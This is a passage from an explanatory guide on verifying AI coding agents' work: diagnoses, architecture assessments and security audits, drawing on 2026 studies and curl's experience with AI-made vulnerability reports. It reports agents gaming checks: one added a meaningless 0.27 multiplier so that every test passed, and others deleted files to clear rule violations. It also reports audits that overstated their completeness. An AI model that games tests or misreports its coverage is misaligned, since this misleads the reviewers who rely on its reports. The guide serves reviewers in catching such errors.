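An unsupported diagnosis may be enough to decide where to look first, but it is a poor basis for a repair because the team still doesn't know which line or setting to change. The reader of a report also can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one, since the agent may present both as established facts, as happened in some of the work reports discussed earlier.

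### A wrong explanation that passed every test

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an agent that held on to a wrong explanation despite having excellent tests. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code through 57 sessions in April 2026 as it wrote software that predicts how galaxies cluster. At every stage, the agent could compare its results with the correct outputs from an established program.

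Nguyen documented 15 problems. The agent solved ten alone by comparing its output with the reference, and Nguyen sped up work on two more by noticing that some numbers were the wrong size. Neither the tests nor the agent's own reasoning solved the other three.

One wrong design assumption kept the agent busy for 33 sessions. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint pattern in the spacing of galaxies, which later movements of matter have blurred. The agent's design treated the blurring as equal in every direction, but in the observations the software was meant to predict, it depends on the angle to the observer's line of sight. Six outputs were wrong by 8% to 86%. The agent adjusted one number after another, and each change improved one output while making another worse.

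When Nguyen asked the agent to consider whether the whole design was wrong, it defended the design and kept adjusting. It rebuilt that part of the program only after Nguyen told it about the effect of direction. The rebuild took a single session, and the errors fell to about 2% or less.

Two of the program's nine outputs were still slightly off. The agent added a multiplier to one formula and tried values between 0 and 1. With 0.27, all nine outputs were within 1% of the reference and every test passed. Nguyen had banned "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent treated the multiplier as an ordinary parameter of the formula.

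Nguyen asked what the 0.27 multiplier represented in the theory, and the agent confirmed that it represented nothing. Setting it to zero raised errors above 1%, a sign that it had been compensating for a fault elsewhere. One formula still treated the blurring as equal in all directions. A three-line correction to the code allowed all nine outputs to pass without the multiplier. Nguyen argues that the version with 0.27 would have given wrong predictions for a universe whose properties differed from those in the tests.

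This is one project with one supervisor, and newer models might do better. The project's log did not record who proposed each fix, so who gets credit depends partly on Nguyen's memory. Nguyen also intervened mainly when the agent was stuck, which makes it hard to compare Nguyen's judgement with the agent's. The 0.27 multiplier example depends less on who proposed what, because anyone can see that a meaningless number made the tests pass.

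### Predict, run and remove

To check an explanation, a reviewer first turns it into a prediction that could fail, because an explanation that fits every possible result can't be tested. For example, if the explanation is that the exchange rates are out of date, payments in foreign currencies should have the wrong dollar value and payments already in dollars should be right. If the dollar payments are wrong too, the explanation is false or incomplete.

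The reviewer then needs a rival explanation and a test for which the two explanations predict different results. In the revenue example, Kwok and colleagues planted a misleading report that blamed the dashboard's own calculation. Wrong exchange rates would also produce a low figure on the dashboard, so looking at the dashboard again can't show which explanation is right. However, the dashboard takes its figures from a revenue table, which someone can add up directly. The table should add up to $127 million if the dashboard's calculation is wrong, or to $124 million, the same as the dashboard, if the exchange rates are wrong.

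A result of $124 million rules out the dashboard as the only fault, but it doesn't prove that the rates are to blame, because the error could be in any step before the table. To test the rates, the reviewer loads the correct day's rates into a copy of the system, changes nothing else and runs the calculation again. If the rates are the cause, the total should rise to $127 million, then fall back to $124 million when the reviewer restores the old rates.

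The same steps work when the blamed component is one that reports many errors. If the cart service is broken, other programs should still be able to reach inventory, but if inventory is unreachable, their requests should fail too. More error messages from the cart would not have distinguished these explanations, but one request from another program would have.

An agent can do most of the work of checking an explanation. Before the agent runs anything, the reviewer can ask it for the strongest rival explanation, a test that would give different results under the two explanations, and a prediction of the result under each. If the agent writes the predictions afterwards, it can easily fit them to the result. After the test runs, the reviewer should check it in the execution record, like any other work the agent reports.

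### Why a successful fix does not prove the diagnosis

A change can make a failure disappear without fixing its cause, so the disappearance doesn't prove that the diagnosis behind the change was right. Multiplying the company's revenue by 127/124 would correct the dashboard today but give a wrong figure once the rates or the mix of currencies changed. The 0.27 multiplier worked the same way. To catch such a fix, a reviewer can test it under conditions its author did not use and ask where every new number or special case comes from.

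Installing a fix usually restarts the program, which clears its memory and reopens its connections. If the old version also recovers after a restart, the new code may not have contributed to the improvement.

Intermittent failures can stop by chance. If a fault appears independently in one run out of ten, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will all succeed without a fix (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). It takes 29 successful runs to bring that chance below 5%. It is more efficient to find conditions that make the failure happen every time, then test the fix under those conditions.

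A change can stop a failure by removing something the failure needs, without removing the fault. A shop that turned off its confirmation emails would stop sending duplicates, but this wouldn't show that email was the problem. The change should be as narrow as possible and leave the rest of the system working. It also helps to restore the supposed cause and see whether the failure returns. If it does, the reviewer has shown only that this cause produces the failure under the test's conditions, and another fault may produce the same symptom elsewhere.

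### Checking sentence B

The second sentence of the invented report is "The system retries failed order confirmations, and duplicates cannot occur." According to the report, the notifications module checks for an earlier confirmation before sending one. The head of the shop's team opens the file the agent cites and finds the check where the report places it.

The module first checks for a record that it has already confirmed the order, and stops if there is one. Otherwise it sends the email to the mail server, waits for the server to reply that it has accepted the message, and then writes the record. Every five minutes, the module repeats these steps for any paid order that has no record.

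The lead notices that the check depends entirely on the record, and that the module writes the record last. This suggests that, contrary to the agent's explanation, the check prevents duplicates only if the module receives confirmation that the first email was accepted. The lead sets up a copy of the system with a practice payment service and a test mailbox, and works out what should happen under each explanation.

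| Test | Emails if duplicates cannot occur | Emails if the check works only after a recorded success | Emails received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place an ordinary order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn the mail server off, place an order, then turn it on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut the connection after the server accepts the email but before its reply arrives | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The first two tests can't distinguish between the explanations, however often the lead repeats them. The second test does support the claim that the system retries failed confirmations, at least when the mail server is unavailable. In the third test, the server accepts the email but the module is never notified. The module treats the attempt as a failure, writes no record and sends the email again five minutes later.

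To check whether the missing record is the cause, the lead repeats the third test and writes the record by hand before the next retry. The customer gets one email, compared with two when the lead repeats the test without adding the record. Turning off retries would also have prevented the second email, but it would have been a poor test because it would also stop the system from recovering after real failures.

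Suppose the agent had instead blamed the duplicates on retrying too soon and lengthened the retry interval from five minutes to an hour. A test that monitored the mailbox for ten minutes would then find only one email and appear to confirm the diagnosis, even though the second email would arrive 50 minutes after the test ended.

The agent described the check correctly but drew too strong a conclusion from it. An accurate version of sentence B would be: "The system retries a confirmation if it has no record of sending it. A customer can receive two confirmations if the connection fails after the mail server accepts the first." If the third test had produced a single email, the lead would still have needed to consider other interruptions, such as a crash just before the module writes the record.

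## Checking an assessment of the architecture

Language models know the textbook principles of software architecture well but can still describe a particular system incorrectly. They are most reliable about structure they can see in the code, and less reliable about deployment, project rules that aren't evident from the code, and the full set of links between modules. A reviewer can check much of an assessment by using an ordinary tool to extract the system's actual dependencies and compare them with the intended ones. The comparison shows where the system departs from its design, but people still have to judge whether a departure matters.

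### Intended and built structure

Software architecture is how a system is divided into parts, such as modules, and the decisions about how those parts may use each other. A module depends on any other module it needs in order to work, such as one whose functions it calls.

*Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2026), a review of 284 studies of architectural erosion, describes erosion as accumulating through undocumented changes, broken rules and routine maintenance, and rarely resulting from one bad decision. Some writers use "erosion" for changes that break the design and "drift" for changes the design never covered, but many use the words interchangeably.

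Open-source projects rarely document their intended design, so *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) counts warning signs, such as circular dependencies between modules, instead of comparing the code with the design. An agent that has seen only the code can't make that comparison either. It can report a circular dependency, but if it writes that the system follows its intended design, the reviewer should ask where it found that design.

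### Textbook knowledge and knowledge of a system

For *SAKE* (2026), Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam wrote 2,154 multiple-choice questions about architecture and tested 11 models on them. All the models scored between 89% and 94%. Without worked examples in the prompt, they averaged 98% on questions about qualities such as security and performance, and 90% on choosing a design to achieve those qualities. On the design questions, average accuracy fell from about 95% on the shortest to about 87% on the longest, perhaps because the longer ones contained more plausible alternatives. Real systems contain far more detail than any of these questions. Santilli and colleagues say that models need the knowledge tested here to give good design advice, but that it isn't enough on its own.

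*ArchBench* (Adnan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) contains five tasks that are closer to everyday work. In four, the model writes something new, such as a record of a design decision or a small service. In the fifth, it finds the code files that implement each part of a documented architecture. None of the tasks involves analyzing dependencies or detecting structural flaws, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model can assess an existing system.

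In an early study cited by Santilli and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answered questions about Hadoop's file system poorly, with precision of about 40% and recall of about 59%, but that model is long obsolete. For *CIAO* (2026), De Luca, Santilli and colleagues had GPT-5 write architecture documentation for 22 repositories and asked a developer of each to rate it. Nineteen of the 22 agreed that the components section matched the code. Developers disagreed more with the overview and the description of outside systems, and only 11 said they would use the document as a reliable reference.

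The developers most often named the diagrams as the valuable part, but they also complained most often about mistakes in them, followed by problems with the description of deployment. Each arrow in a diagram is a checkable claim, although it may not look like one. These ratings measure developers' opinions of the documents, and most of the developers were academics. A developer who had forgotten part of their own system could have missed an error in the document's description of it.

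In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) directly measured how correctly agents mapped the dependencies in three projects of 27 to 30 modules each. A program generated the projects, so Sapunov knew every true dependency.

| Model | Share of listed dependencies that were real (precision) | Share of real dependencies listed (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 78% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 50% |
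| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 21% |

The agents had only 20 actions each, too few to open every file, and a correct link in the wrong format did not count. A current agent without those limits should find many more links. Sapunov also ran each model only once per project and calls the results preliminary. Even so, Sonnet's result illustrates a risk for claims about every module, such as sentence C of the invented report, because a map with almost no false dependencies can still leave out the one that breaks a rule.

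### Decisions the code can and cannot settle

Some teams write architectural decision records, short documents that each describe a decision, its context and its expected consequences. For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), Su, Bakhtin and colleagues collected 980 of these records from 109 open-source projects. One model judged whether the code followed each decision, violated it, or didn't provide enough information to tell. Three other models then used the same material to judge whether the first model's answer was right.

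The four models agreed substantially, with a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. This probably overstates how much they would agree independently, because three of them had seen the first one's answer. The models were right on 83% to 91% of the 305 decisions that the researchers checked by hand.

The most accurate model correctly classified every architectural decision that the code followed and 88% of those it violated, but only 69% of those that could not be judged from the code. About one in ten of its "followed" verdicts was wrong. Reviewers should therefore look carefully at the decisions an agent marks as followed, and check whether a violation of each one would be visible in the code.

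Su and colleagues examined 92 decisions that models had misjudged. Of these, 42% concerned infrastructure and deployment, 26% general principles, and 17% interactions between modules. The decision to use a certain library is easy to see in the code, but a decision to run the system in two data centres may appear only in a hosting company's settings, and a rule that a second team must approve each release may not appear in the repository at all.

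The study's design probably made deployment decisions harder to judge. The models saw five code excerpts per decision, and the researchers had selected only source code files, so the models may never have seen the relevant settings. The researchers also told the models to count a decision as broken if no excerpt showed any trace of it, so a failed search could be counted as a violation. The models were small, with 8 to 15 billion parameters. A current coding agent can search the whole project and open its settings files, so the study is better evidence about which decisions are hard to judge than about how often today's agents get them wrong.

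*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested much newer models on a related task. Wynter planted defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects, then had Claude Code review and repair each one five times with each of three models. When the defect was visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name, each model repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. When the defect broke a rule about layering or required tests, the models succeeded in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs. When they were given findings from a tool that checked for violations of those rules, they succeeded in 35 to 45.

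Wynter's company makes the checker, but a large improvement would make sense with any such product, because its findings gave the agents the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. The experiment measured repairs, so an agent that noticed a violation but handled it badly counted as a failure. Without the checker, the agents also usually edited pull requests that contained no defect. An agent asked to assess an architecture may similarly miss the team's real rules and object to code that breaks none of them.

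### Claims that come from instruction files

Many projects have an instruction file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that coding agents load at the start of every session. These files often describe the project's architecture. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared such descriptions with the code in 3,346 open-source projects.

Ghimire and Damian estimate that about 2.2% of 41,090 statements about where files and folders are located were wrong, similar to the rate in the introductory files that projects write for people. When a later change made a correct statement out of date, somebody fixed it in 61% of cases, usually in the commit that moved the code. Statements not corrected then tended to stay wrong, and those still uncorrected had typically been out of date for about two months.

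Rules about dependencies were much less accurate. Ghimire and Damian found 184 rules that a program could check, such as a ban on importing one part of a project into another. They confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The true number is probably higher, since 5 of 40 apparently intact rules they checked by hand also had violations.

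In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. The developers seem to have written down the architecture they wanted. One file banned a standard library from the project's business code, even though that code imported it in 107 places. In a few files, the developers mentioned that they were still phasing something out, but most files had no such warning.

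An agent could easily turn a rule like this into a false finding. It might read "the client never imports server code" at the start of the session, see no violation in the files it opens, and report that the client is independent of the server. The wording would be confident, and the reader might recognise it as what the team has always said. This sequence is an inference. Ghimire and Damian leave it to future experiments to test what agents do when the code already breaks a written rule.

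Reviewers can check for this error by comparing the assessment's wording with the instruction file and the design document. If a sentence closely matches either one, the execution record should show what else the agent did to verify it. Searching the import statements across the whole project would support the claim, but reading only the rule and a few files would not.

### Comparing intended and real dependencies

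In 2001 Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan published a method called the software reflexion model, which makes the comparison explicit. As *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) explains, such a check needs the intended architecture, facts extracted from the implementation, and a mapping that assigns each piece of code to a part of the design. The comparison sorts dependencies into three groups:

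- **Agreements** are both intended and present in the code.
- **Divergences** are present but not intended.
- **Absences** are intended, but the extraction did not find them.

People have to specify the intended architecture, because if an agent infers it from the code, the code will match it almost automatically. A team without a design document has to write down its intended dependencies first, and may discover that its members disagree about them. General-purpose tools can't replace this written description. Wynter ran nine free code-checking tools with their default settings, and together they detected only 8 of 31 planted defects.

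Extracting the dependencies needs no AI, because most popular programming languages have tools that list which files import or call which others. Mapping files to modules takes more thought, because if someone assigns a pricing file to the cart module, all of that file's dependencies will appear in the wrong place. The mapping takes minutes for a system of 12 modules with one folder each, but it is much harder for an old system whose folders don't follow the design. *When Does the Dependency Graph Help Code-to-Architecture Mapping?* (2026) treats automating the mapping as a research problem.

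An agent can draft the mapping and leave the extraction to the tool. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues divided the work this way in *A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery* (2026) to find standard security designs in 93 projects. An agent located the code that played each role in the design, scoring 0.84 out of 1, and a program then traced the calls between those pieces, scoring 0.66. This worked better than asking a model to do everything in one step. The reviewer should spot-check an agent's mapping, particularly files with vague names such as "utilities" or "common".

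The extracted list also helps the agent. Pan, Mao and colleagues (2026) found in *ArchAgent* that supplying dependencies made the architectures their system produced more accurate. A reviewer can therefore extract the list before requesting an assessment and ask the agent to explain it rather than rediscover it.

### What extraction misses

A static tool, which reads the code without running it, can miss several kinds of dependency. A program may not select which module to call until it is running. A settings file, rather than an import statement, may list the modules to load. Two modules may read and write the same database table without calling each other, so a change one makes to the table can break the other.

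Tools that check dependencies can miss many of them. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten such tools reported, on average, 77% of the dependencies in the test code. In Sapunov's generated projects, following imports alone would miss about a third of the links. The agents didn't make up for this, since none found more than 18% of the run-time calls between modules. Two did find every link that came from a settings file.

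To look for hidden links, the reviewer can search the settings files for module names, list which modules use each database table, and record the calls between modules while the system handles typical work. The recording covers only calls made during that period, so it will miss a module that runs once a year to close the accounts, unless someone triggers it. Besides missing hidden links, static tools also report dependencies in code that no longer runs.

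A single forbidden dependency refutes a claim that every module complies with the architecture, but if a tool finds none, that supports the claim only for the kinds of dependency it can detect.

### Turning rules into tests

An architecture that follows its rules today may break them after next week's changes, so lasting rules are worth turning into automated tests. ArchUnit, a Java library, lets developers write a rule such as "the interface layer must not use the data access layer" as a test that runs with the rest of the suite. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that derives similar checks from agents' instruction files. Some rules are more about meaning than dependencies, such as not writing directly to another component's stored settings. For those, ContextCov uses a language model to judge each change and warns of possible violations.

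If the code already breaks a rule, the test for that rule will fail from the first day. The team can list the existing violations as known exceptions, so that the test fails only on new ones. Ghimire and Damian cite research suggesting that regular checks help. In one industrial study, fewer than half of the violations a tool had found were gone four months later. Where a check ran automatically with each change, the team fixed the violations before each release.

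A passing architecture test doesn't show that a repair was acceptable, because deleting the offending code also removes the violation. Wynter's checker normally warned agents when they had deleted a file that the pull request added. With that warning turned off, the three models deleted such a file and cleared the defect in 19, 29 and 17 of 125 runs. A repair to a layering violation should also pass tests of the feature.

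### Checking sentence C

Sentence C of the invented report reads, "Every module respects the intended layering." The head of the shop's team first checks the execution record, which shows that the agent read the design document and opened files in seven of the 12 modules but never searched for calls between layers. The claim is unsupported for at least the other five modules, and its wording is close to that of the design document.

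The design document includes a diagram with 14 intended dependencies. The lead maps each folder to its module and runs a static tool, which finds 17 dependencies. Thirteen match the diagram, so there are 13 agreements, four divergences and one absence. These are the five that don't match:

| Dependency | Result | Does the layering rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Storefront uses catalogue store | Divergence | No, it skips the business rules layer |
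| Admin panel uses order store | Divergence | No, it skips the business rules layer |
| Order store uses pricing | Divergence | No, it goes up a layer |
| Returns uses payments | Divergence | Yes, both are in the business rules layer |
| Payments uses notifications | Absence | Yes, both are in the business rules layer |

The lead opens the code behind each divergence and confirms that all four are in use. Three of them break the layering rule, so sentence C is false. In the fourth, the returns module calls payments to refund customers. This call breaks no rule but is missing from the diagram, most likely because nobody updated the diagram when the team added refunds.

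The absence is a gap in the extraction. When the lead tested sentence B, an ordinary order produced a confirmation email, so something must connect payments to notifications. The lead finds a settings file that names notifications as the module to run after each successful payment. The static tool missed this intended dependency because there was no import or call for it to detect.

None of this shows how much the three violations matter, and engineers who agree on every fact in the table can still disagree about that. For example, the admin panel reads the order store directly to produce a monthly sales report. One engineer might leave this alone because the panel only reads data and has worked for years. Another might want the panel to go through the orders module, because any change to how the shop stores orders could break the report.

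The lead may be able to narrow the disagreement by checking how often the order store has changed, whether such changes have broken the report before, and whether the shortcut avoids a permission check in the orders module. If the shortcut avoids a check and lets staff see orders that they shouldn't, the violation is also a security defect. Otherwise the team has to weigh the effort of a repair against problems that may never occur. An agent's label of "critical" is only an opinion, so the lead should ask what harm the agent predicts and check that prediction.

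The team can change the code, change the design or accept an exception. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which architects often changed the design instead of the code. Changing the design is reasonable for refunds, where the diagram was out of date. But if a team redraws the diagram after every violation, the code will always match it and the comparison will no longer reveal problems. Whether the system needs restructuring is a separate question because it concerns a recommendation.

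For now, the lead replaces sentence C with a narrower one: "Three known dependencies break the layering: storefront to catalogue store, admin panel to order store, and order store to pricing." The lead also adds a layering test that lists those three as exceptions, so that a fourth would make the test fail the next time the suite runs.

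## Checking an audit and its claim to be complete

In November 2026 an AI scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program. The maintainers found that 41 of the reports described real problems, but only five of those were vulnerabilities. Agents' claims to have found everything are even less reliable. In tests from early 2026, the best agent found about half of a set of known vulnerabilities and declared one flawed component secure. A reviewer can usually check whether a single finding is real by trying to reproduce it. The number of missed defects is harder to establish, but planting known defects or comparing two audits gives a rough estimate. A formal proof can rule out a whole class of defects if someone has described that class precisely.

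### Precision and recall

Suppose a program has ten security flaws. An audit lists eight problems, and six of them are real. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%.

An agent can often improve either precision or recall by letting the other get worse. If it reports every suspicious line, it will miss fewer flaws but raise more false alarms. If it reports only what it is sure of, nearly everything it lists will be real, but it will miss more flaws. A reader can measure precision by checking the eight listed problems, but can't measure recall without already knowing that there were ten flaws.

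An audit's precision also depends on what counts as a real finding. A bug is any mistake in a program, while a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do harm. An audit that calls every bug a vulnerability may describe the mistakes correctly but overstate how dangerous they are.

### How much agents find

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark built with the investment firm Paradigm. It uses about 120 serious vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. The benchmark scores three jobs separately:

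- **Detect.** The agent audits the code and scores a point for each vulnerability that human auditors had reported.
- **Patch.** The agent changes the code so that the attack fails and the program still works.
- **Exploit.** The agent attacks a running copy of the contract and tries to take its funds.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports best scores of 45.6% for detecting vulnerabilities, 41.5% for patching them and 72% for exploiting them. OpenAI attributes the strong exploit results to an explicit goal, since the agent keeps trying until the funds are gone. In detection, agents sometimes stopped after finding one problem. An auditing agent gets no signal that it has finished comparable to the movement of money that an attacking agent can see.

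The exploit tasks covered a smaller, selected set of vulnerabilities, so the scores are not directly comparable. Another experiment gives better evidence that finding the vulnerability is the hard part. The Decoder reports that hints about a vulnerability's location raised agents' exploit success from 63% to 96% and their patching success from 39% to 94%.

In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) repeated the detection test with 26 combinations of model, harness and settings. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, found 47.5% of the vulnerabilities. They also collected 22 real attacks that happened after every model they tested was released, so the models could not have read about them in training. Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade (65%).

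No agent exploited any of the 22 flaws in six hours. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that finding flaws is not the main obstacle. The two results are compatible, though, because an attack on a live financial system may need a long chain of transactions across several contracts, while an agent only has to describe a flaw correctly to get credit for detecting it. The detection scores matter more to someone reading an audit, and by that measure even the best of these agents missed a large share of serious flaws.

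Results also varied with the setup and the test set. GPT-5.3-Codex found between 21.7% and 29.2% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities, depending on its harness and settings, and giving it more time to reason did not reliably help. Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools came second on the benchmark but last of eight on the recent attacks. Peng and colleagues ran most combinations only once, so chance may explain some of these differences. All the models date from February 2026 or earlier, and current ones probably find more.

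Both studies measure recall and provide little evidence about precision. OpenAI acknowledges that when an agent reports something the human auditors did not, the benchmark provides no way to distinguish a new discovery from a false alarm. The benchmark's answer key may also contain errors. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, reviewed part of the benchmark and concluded that at least four of its "high severity" vulnerabilities do not work as attacks. An agent that correctly left those four out would have lost points.

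### The reports sent to curl

The best public evidence on precision comes from curl, software that transfers data over the internet and has an estimated 30 billion installations. Its maintainers examine every security report they receive, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the results.

In May 2025 Stenberg wrote that the project had not received a single valid security report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025). Two months later, in *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of the year's reports were AI "slop", meaning worthless machine-written text. Only about 5% of all reports had described a genuine vulnerability. Three or four people spent between 30 minutes and three hours each on every report.

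In December 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, noted that two of the week's six reports were slop, but that people had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and from March the slop almost disappeared. By April, nearly every report involved AI, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*).

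This change could reflect better models, but it could also reflect a change in who was reporting, since ending the payments removed the incentive to send in guesses. The maintainers' own scans also suggest that the models improved. In March, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 20, 2026*, described running an AI code analyser at its highest setting. It reported almost 100 issues, and he put its accuracy at perhaps 80% to 90%.

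The 45 reports in November came from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects for security flaws. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The opposite of the truth | 1 |

The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if every real problem counts. The first figure is low partly because the project's maintainers had recently raised the threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Experts also find it hard to tell vulnerabilities from other bugs. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, described confirming a vulnerability and then deciding that it was just a bug.

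A long list of reports takes a lot of time to check, even when a high share of them describe real problems. If each of 45 reports took three people half an hour, the low end of Stenberg's 2025 estimate, checking them all would take nearly 70 working hours. In May 2026, when more than one report was arriving every day, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary*, a page of posts from his blog, that checking them took up almost all his days. The maintainers refused to take any vulnerability reports in July so that they could recover.

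### Checking a single finding

Reviewers should first ask for a reproduction, an input or short program that makes the flaw appear. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a vulnerability, but Stenberg says AI tools now often produce good ones. If an agent cannot supply a reproduction, its finding may still be right, but reviewers should deal with the findings that have one first.

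The reviewer then runs the reproduction on a separate copy of the system, with the same code version and settings as the real one. The reproduction has to run to the end and cause the harm the report describes. Two of the EVMbench vulnerabilities that OpenZeppelin rejected show why this check is needed.

In one, the supposed attack made a number fall below zero so that it wrapped around to a huge positive value. Older versions of the programming language allowed this, but the contract's version stops with an error instead. In the other, the attacker interrupted a withdrawal to start another one before the contract had updated the balance. The demonstration checked the balance during the interruption, when it was still out of date. If the demonstration had continued, the contract would have subtracted every withdrawal and cancelled the whole sequence because the attacker did not own enough.

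Next, the reviewer checks whether an attacker can reach the flaw. A function may mishandle a negative number, but this does no harm if every path to it rejects negative numbers first. The reviewer also checks who can send the input, since a flaw that any visitor can trigger is more urgent than one that only an administrator can trigger. Stenberg complains that many AI-written reports combine options or steps that no real application would use.

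The most serious flaw that curl fixed in 2026 shows how much this step can affect the verdict. An engineer at Anthropic reported it in September, with a complete environment for reproducing the attack. A malicious server could make curl use memory it had already released, an error called use-after-free, and then run the attacker's code. But the attack only worked if the victim uploaded a file of about 135 kilobytes to that server, and if the attacker knew the processor type and could predict how the program would arrange its memory. The maintainers judged that a real attempt would most likely just crash the program, and rated the flaw "high" instead of "critical".

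If the reviewer can't reproduce the attack on their own machine, the code may still be vulnerable, because this kind of attack can depend on details that differ between computers. The reviewer can ask the agent which conditions it relied on and try again under those conditions.

Reviewers can also check an audit's findings against the project's documentation. In May 2026, curl received a report made with Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations. The report listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", meaning only that the agent had checked them itself. After several hours' work, Stenberg and his colleagues accepted one. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

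Even when a finding is real, the suggested fix needs to be tested separately. Some of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but most fixes still needed human work. The one report that had the facts backwards recommended replacing correct code with code that contained the vulnerability it warned about.

### Finding out what the audit covered

An agent cannot have found a defect in code it never examined, so the reviewer compares the files in the execution record with a full list of the project's files. If any are missing from the record, the claim of completeness has no basis. Full coverage supports the claim but doesn't prove it, because an agent can open a file and miss its defects.

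The Mythos report on curl described its coverage in unusual detail. It listed the parts of the program examined, including the code for HTTP/2, a common method of transferring web pages, and stated, "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found." Memory-safety vulnerabilities are errors in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

The maintainers received the report on 6 May. Two weeks later, a researcher at the security company Aisle reported a use-after-free in curl's HTTP/2 code. The curl advisory *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) shows that the flaw was already in several earlier releases, so it was there when Mythos examined the code. In August another researcher reported a second one, which had been in the code even longer, according to curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026).

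Both flaws were minor and involved rarely used features. The report was literally correct, since it stated only what the audit had found, but a reader could easily have taken "zero found" to mean that there were none. Peng and colleagues describe a clearer error on EVMbench, in which Opus 4.6 marked part of a contract as secure when that part contained a serious vulnerability.

According to the Mythos report, several helper agents read files in parallel, and the main agent then checked each problem they suggested against the source code. This check would remove false alarms, which may be why the report contained so few, but it could not recover flaws the helpers had missed. An agent's statement that it "double-checked every finding" is therefore evidence about precision, not recall.

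A list of entry points is more useful than a list of files for an audit of input handling. Before reading the findings, the reviewer writes down every place where outside data enters the system, such as web forms, uploaded files and messages from other companies. The agent can then state which checks it looked for at each entry point and where it found them. If it has no answer for an entry point, the audit has a gap there, even if the agent opened the right file.

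### Planting known defects

A reviewer can estimate recall directly by adding defects to a copy of the system and counting how many the audit finds. If the agent finds eight of ten planted defects, its recall for defects of that kind is roughly 80%. If it also finds 12 real defects, the system probably has about 15 real ones in total (12 divided by 0.8).

The planted defects have to resemble the real ones. People tend to plant simple mistakes, such as a deleted check, while real defects that have survived for years may depend on several modules interacting. The copy should contain no record of the changes, so that the agent can't spot the planted defects from the project's history. The reviewer also needs to keep a list of the planted defects and make sure none of them reaches the real system.

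Checking an audit against ten defects is enough to expose a poor audit but not to show that an audit is good, because an agent that finds three quarters of such defects would still find all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06).

### Checking sentence D

The fourth sentence of the invented report is "The audit found 12 input-handling defects, and no others remain." The shop's team lead first tries each of the 12 findings on a copy of the shop. An order for minus three shirts goes through the storefront and produces a negative total, so the shop would owe the customer money. Only staff can trigger two of the other 11 defects, but the lead reproduces all 11, so the first half of the sentence is true.

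The second half has no basis. When checking the layering, the lead found that the agent had opened files in only seven of the 12 modules, so the agent could not know whether the other five contained defects.

The lead then orders a second audit of the same commit from another company's model. The second agent does not see the first report and must examine all 12 modules. It lists 11 defects, but one is a false alarm because the cart module rejects the bad input before it can do harm. Six of the ten real defects were already on the first list.

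| | In the first audit | Not in the first audit |
|---|---|---|
| In the second audit | 6 | 4 |
| Not in the second audit | 6 | Unknown |

The second audit found six of the 12 defects in the first, or half of them. If it also found half of all the defects in the system, its ten findings imply a total of 20. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

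Estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the audits found 16 different defects (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves an estimated four that neither found.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It would have been 24 defects, with seven still to find, if the two audits had shared five findings, and about 17, with two still to find, if they had shared seven. The lead therefore has to decide carefully whether two differently worded findings describe the same defect. False alarms also distort the estimate, and counting the one in the second audit would have raised it to 22.

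The lead had planted eight defects in the copy that the second agent examined, and left them out of the counts above. The agent found six of the eight, which suggests a recall of 75% and a total of about 13 real defects. The lead has already confirmed 16, so the estimate is too low. Either the planted defects were easier to find than the real ones, or the agent found more of them by chance.

The lead replaces sentence D with "Two audits found 16 input-handling defects, and we have reproduced all of them. We estimate that at least four more remain."

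### Why the estimate is usually too low

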